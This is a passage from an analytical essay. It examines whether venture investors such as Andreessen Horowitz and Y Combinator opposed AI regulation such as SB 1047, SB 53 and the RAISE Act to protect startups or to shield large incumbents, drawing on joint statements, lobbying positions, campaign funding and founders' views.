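On 1 November 2024, a month after Newsom's veto, a16z published a joint statement with Microsoft. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith, signed it along with Andreessen and Horowitz. They wrote that "Little Tech and Big Tech can work successfully together". In July, Andreessen and Horowitz had described incumbents as "out to strangle startup competition in the cradle".

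The statement says that governments should regulate only if the benefits outweigh the costs, and should count unnecessary burdens on startups among the costs. It calls for laws that focus on the misuse of AI. It does not propose a size threshold or any other rule that would treat Microsoft differently from a startup. This part of the statement uses the burden on startups as a reason to regulate all companies more lightly.

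Other proposals would help small companies more. The two firms wanted the government to buy more technology from startups and open public data sets to them, and they asked regulators not to favour any one platform. Microsoft is itself a large government supplier, but it had commercial reasons to agree to much of this because startups rent computing from its cloud service.

The statement is good evidence that Andreessen Horowitz did not regard Microsoft as an opponent on AI regulation, but much weaker evidence that the firm was acting for Microsoft. The two companies had an obvious common interest in OpenAI, and they said openly that they were working together.

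### Did they want an exemption or no rule at all?

We would expect an advocate for small challengers to ask only for an exemption, and one who provides cover for large firms to also end up on the incumbents' side. The table compares the advocates' and incumbents' positions on each law.

| Law | What investors or startups wanted | Where large companies stood |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2023 | Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted no rules for models of any size | Google opposed the top tier; Microsoft wanted rules only for the most capable models |
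| SB 1047, 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator wanted to defeat the bill | Google and Meta objected |
| SB 53, 2025 | Neither firm registered a position | Anthropic supported it; OpenAI opposed it |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | A network backed by both firms wanted a veto | Trade groups for large companies wanted a veto |
| SB 315 in Illinois, 2026 | The same network opposed the bill | OpenAI supported it |

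The advocates' requests mostly support the critics' view. In four of the five cases, the best-known advocates wanted to defeat the rule or keep it from applying to models at all, even though a size test already exempted most startups in the three American cases and negotiators in Brussels were considering a tier for the largest providers.

The behaviour of startups and their advocates after the exemptions was more mixed. Mistral accepted the final AI Act and signed its Code of Practice, though its founders later joined the call to pause the Act. The National Venture Capital Association still asked for a veto of SB 1047 after the August amendments. But neither it, Andreessen Horowitz nor Y Combinator was on the list of opponents of SB 53, which had much lighter duties.

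Startups' dependence on other companies' models complicates this test. A startup that adapts open-weight models benefits from their supply, so it has a good reason to oppose some rules that apply only to Meta. Stigler described the same kind of interest among butter producers, who want the state to suppress margarine but encourage the production of bread, because people eat butter with it. The AI Alliance warned during the veto campaign that SB 1047 would "increase reliance on proprietary systems".

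This is also the best evidence that the investors were sincere. Fewer open models would have meant more customers for OpenAI, in which both Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had stakes. By defending open weights, they were supporting a rival to one of their most valuable investments. Andreessen Horowitz may have expected to gain more from its many smaller companies, or from Meta, but it was not representing OpenAI on this point.

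The Illinois case distinguishes between the explanations better than the other cases do. Protecting ordinary startups doesn't explain the American Innovators Network's opposition to SB 315 well, because those startups would not have to hire an auditor. Protecting OpenAI isn't a good explanation either, because OpenAI wanted the bill. The network's position makes more sense if its backers object to state regulation of AI development in principle, or want to protect companies that may one day cross the bill's threshold.

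The most useful comparison is with groups that had no venture money at stake. EleutherAI and Mozilla also worried about open models, but their letter to Wiener asked for a clearer standard of care and a say in updating the thresholds, not for the bill's defeat. Hugging Face signed it too, although it has outside investors. The letter shows that groups could defend small open-source developers by proposing changes to the bill.

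### The restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026, the Trump administration made Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and made OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Techdirt's Mike Masnick. Both actions controlled AI development much more directly than anything in SB 53. Andreessen and Horowitz had backed Trump in 2024 partly because they thought the Biden administration would restrict powerful models, but Masnick found no public criticism of the 2026 actions from them.

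Their silence is hard to explain if they were defending startups, because the new controls were especially opaque for small companies. Another Techdirt article reports that the White House would not share its testing criteria or say which models it would test. Smaller startups did not know where they stood, and some critics thought the secrecy would favour larger companies. (The administration reportedly planned to exclude open models, which startups would have welcomed.)

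But if the firm was providing cover for incumbents, its silence is equally puzzling, since the restrictions applied to OpenAI, one of its investments. Masnick's explanation, that the two founders valued access more than policy, fits better. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reported in February that senior White House officials considering moves on AI regularly called the firm before anyone else outside the government. With that access, the firm may also have objected privately, so its public silence doesn't prove Masnick right.

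The restrictions also help explain why incumbents came to favour legislation in 2026. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at frontier companies told Politico that Trump's improvised approach had done more damage than anything Biden proposed. They wanted a formal framework. Yandle had observed that companies often want relief through regulation and not from it. On this account, OpenAI could support a national law without planning to keep out startups, because predictable duties were better than an order to withhold a model. Legislation might both make duties predictable and keep out startups, though, and the preemption that large companies usually ask for would remove state laws they dislike.

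### Who paid for the campaigns

Investors paid for most of the American advocacy done in the name of startups. Andreessen Horowitz set up the website against SB 1047 and, with Y Combinator, backed the New York network. Its two founders supplied two-thirds of the money for Leading the Future, the AI super PAC. Common Dreams puts spending by the firm and its founders at $115 million for the 2026 midterm cycle. That is more than twice what the founders gave to Leading the Future, and some of the rest probably went to other causes such as cryptocurrency.

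Investor funding does not show whether the advocacy serves startups or large firms, because startups would need someone else to pay for it in either case. But it does mean that investors decided which startup concerns to pursue. Few young companies would choose to spend millions of dollars opposing a New York congressional candidate whose law did not apply to them.

John O'Farrell, the first general partner Andreessen Horowitz hired, criticised the super PAC's spending in *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy* (2026). He believes the super PAC aimed to intimidate politicians who engaged too aggressively with AI regulation. But he doesn't accuse his former colleagues of using startups as cover, and he accepts that they really fear bad regulation. He also opposed the spending by the rival network that Anthropic supports.

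### What startup founders think

No one appears to have published a survey of startup founders on these thresholds. The 2024 letter, with more than 140 signatures, is the largest collection of their views, but Y Combinator organised it, and most of the companies that signed had a financial tie to the firm. The signatories were also responding to a description of the bill that was wrong about prison and about ordinary software, though many may have sincerely opposed the bill as described.

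Some founders outside the group agreed with it. Simon Bain, chief executive of OmniIndex in San Jose, had not signed, but told ITPro that regulators should stop wasting time on "scaremongering and kill switches". Engine, the startup association, told Wiener that it works with thousands of startups and usually focuses on federal policy, but had followed SB 1047 because it could affect them. Working with startups is not the same as polling them on a bill, although an association that misjudged their views for long would probably lose their support.

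Other founders took the opposite side. Elicit supported SB 53, and some startups supported the RAISE Act. Senator Scott Wiener's office also listed startup founders among those who responded to the passage of SB 53, but a sponsor's press release is no more representative than Y Combinator's letter.

Supporters of SB 1047 also cited *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. The institute surveyed 1,000 voters on 9 July 2024, with a margin of error of 5.2 points. If one in ten respondents worked in technology, the margin for that group alone would be about 16 points. An employee at Google and the founder of a five-person company may also have very different views on a law for frontier developers.

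Founders' financial interests may now be moving closer to those of the largest laboratory. Altman offered every startup in a recent Y Combinator class $2 million in OpenAI tokens, which pay for use of its models, in exchange for equity, according to Feedbagel's *Sam Altman offers $2M in OpenAI tokens to every Y Combinator startup*, which summarises other outlets' reports. Startups that accept will have OpenAI as both supplier and shareholder. The offer came too late to influence the 2024 letter, but it would matter to anyone relying on a similar letter from Y Combinator's companies today.
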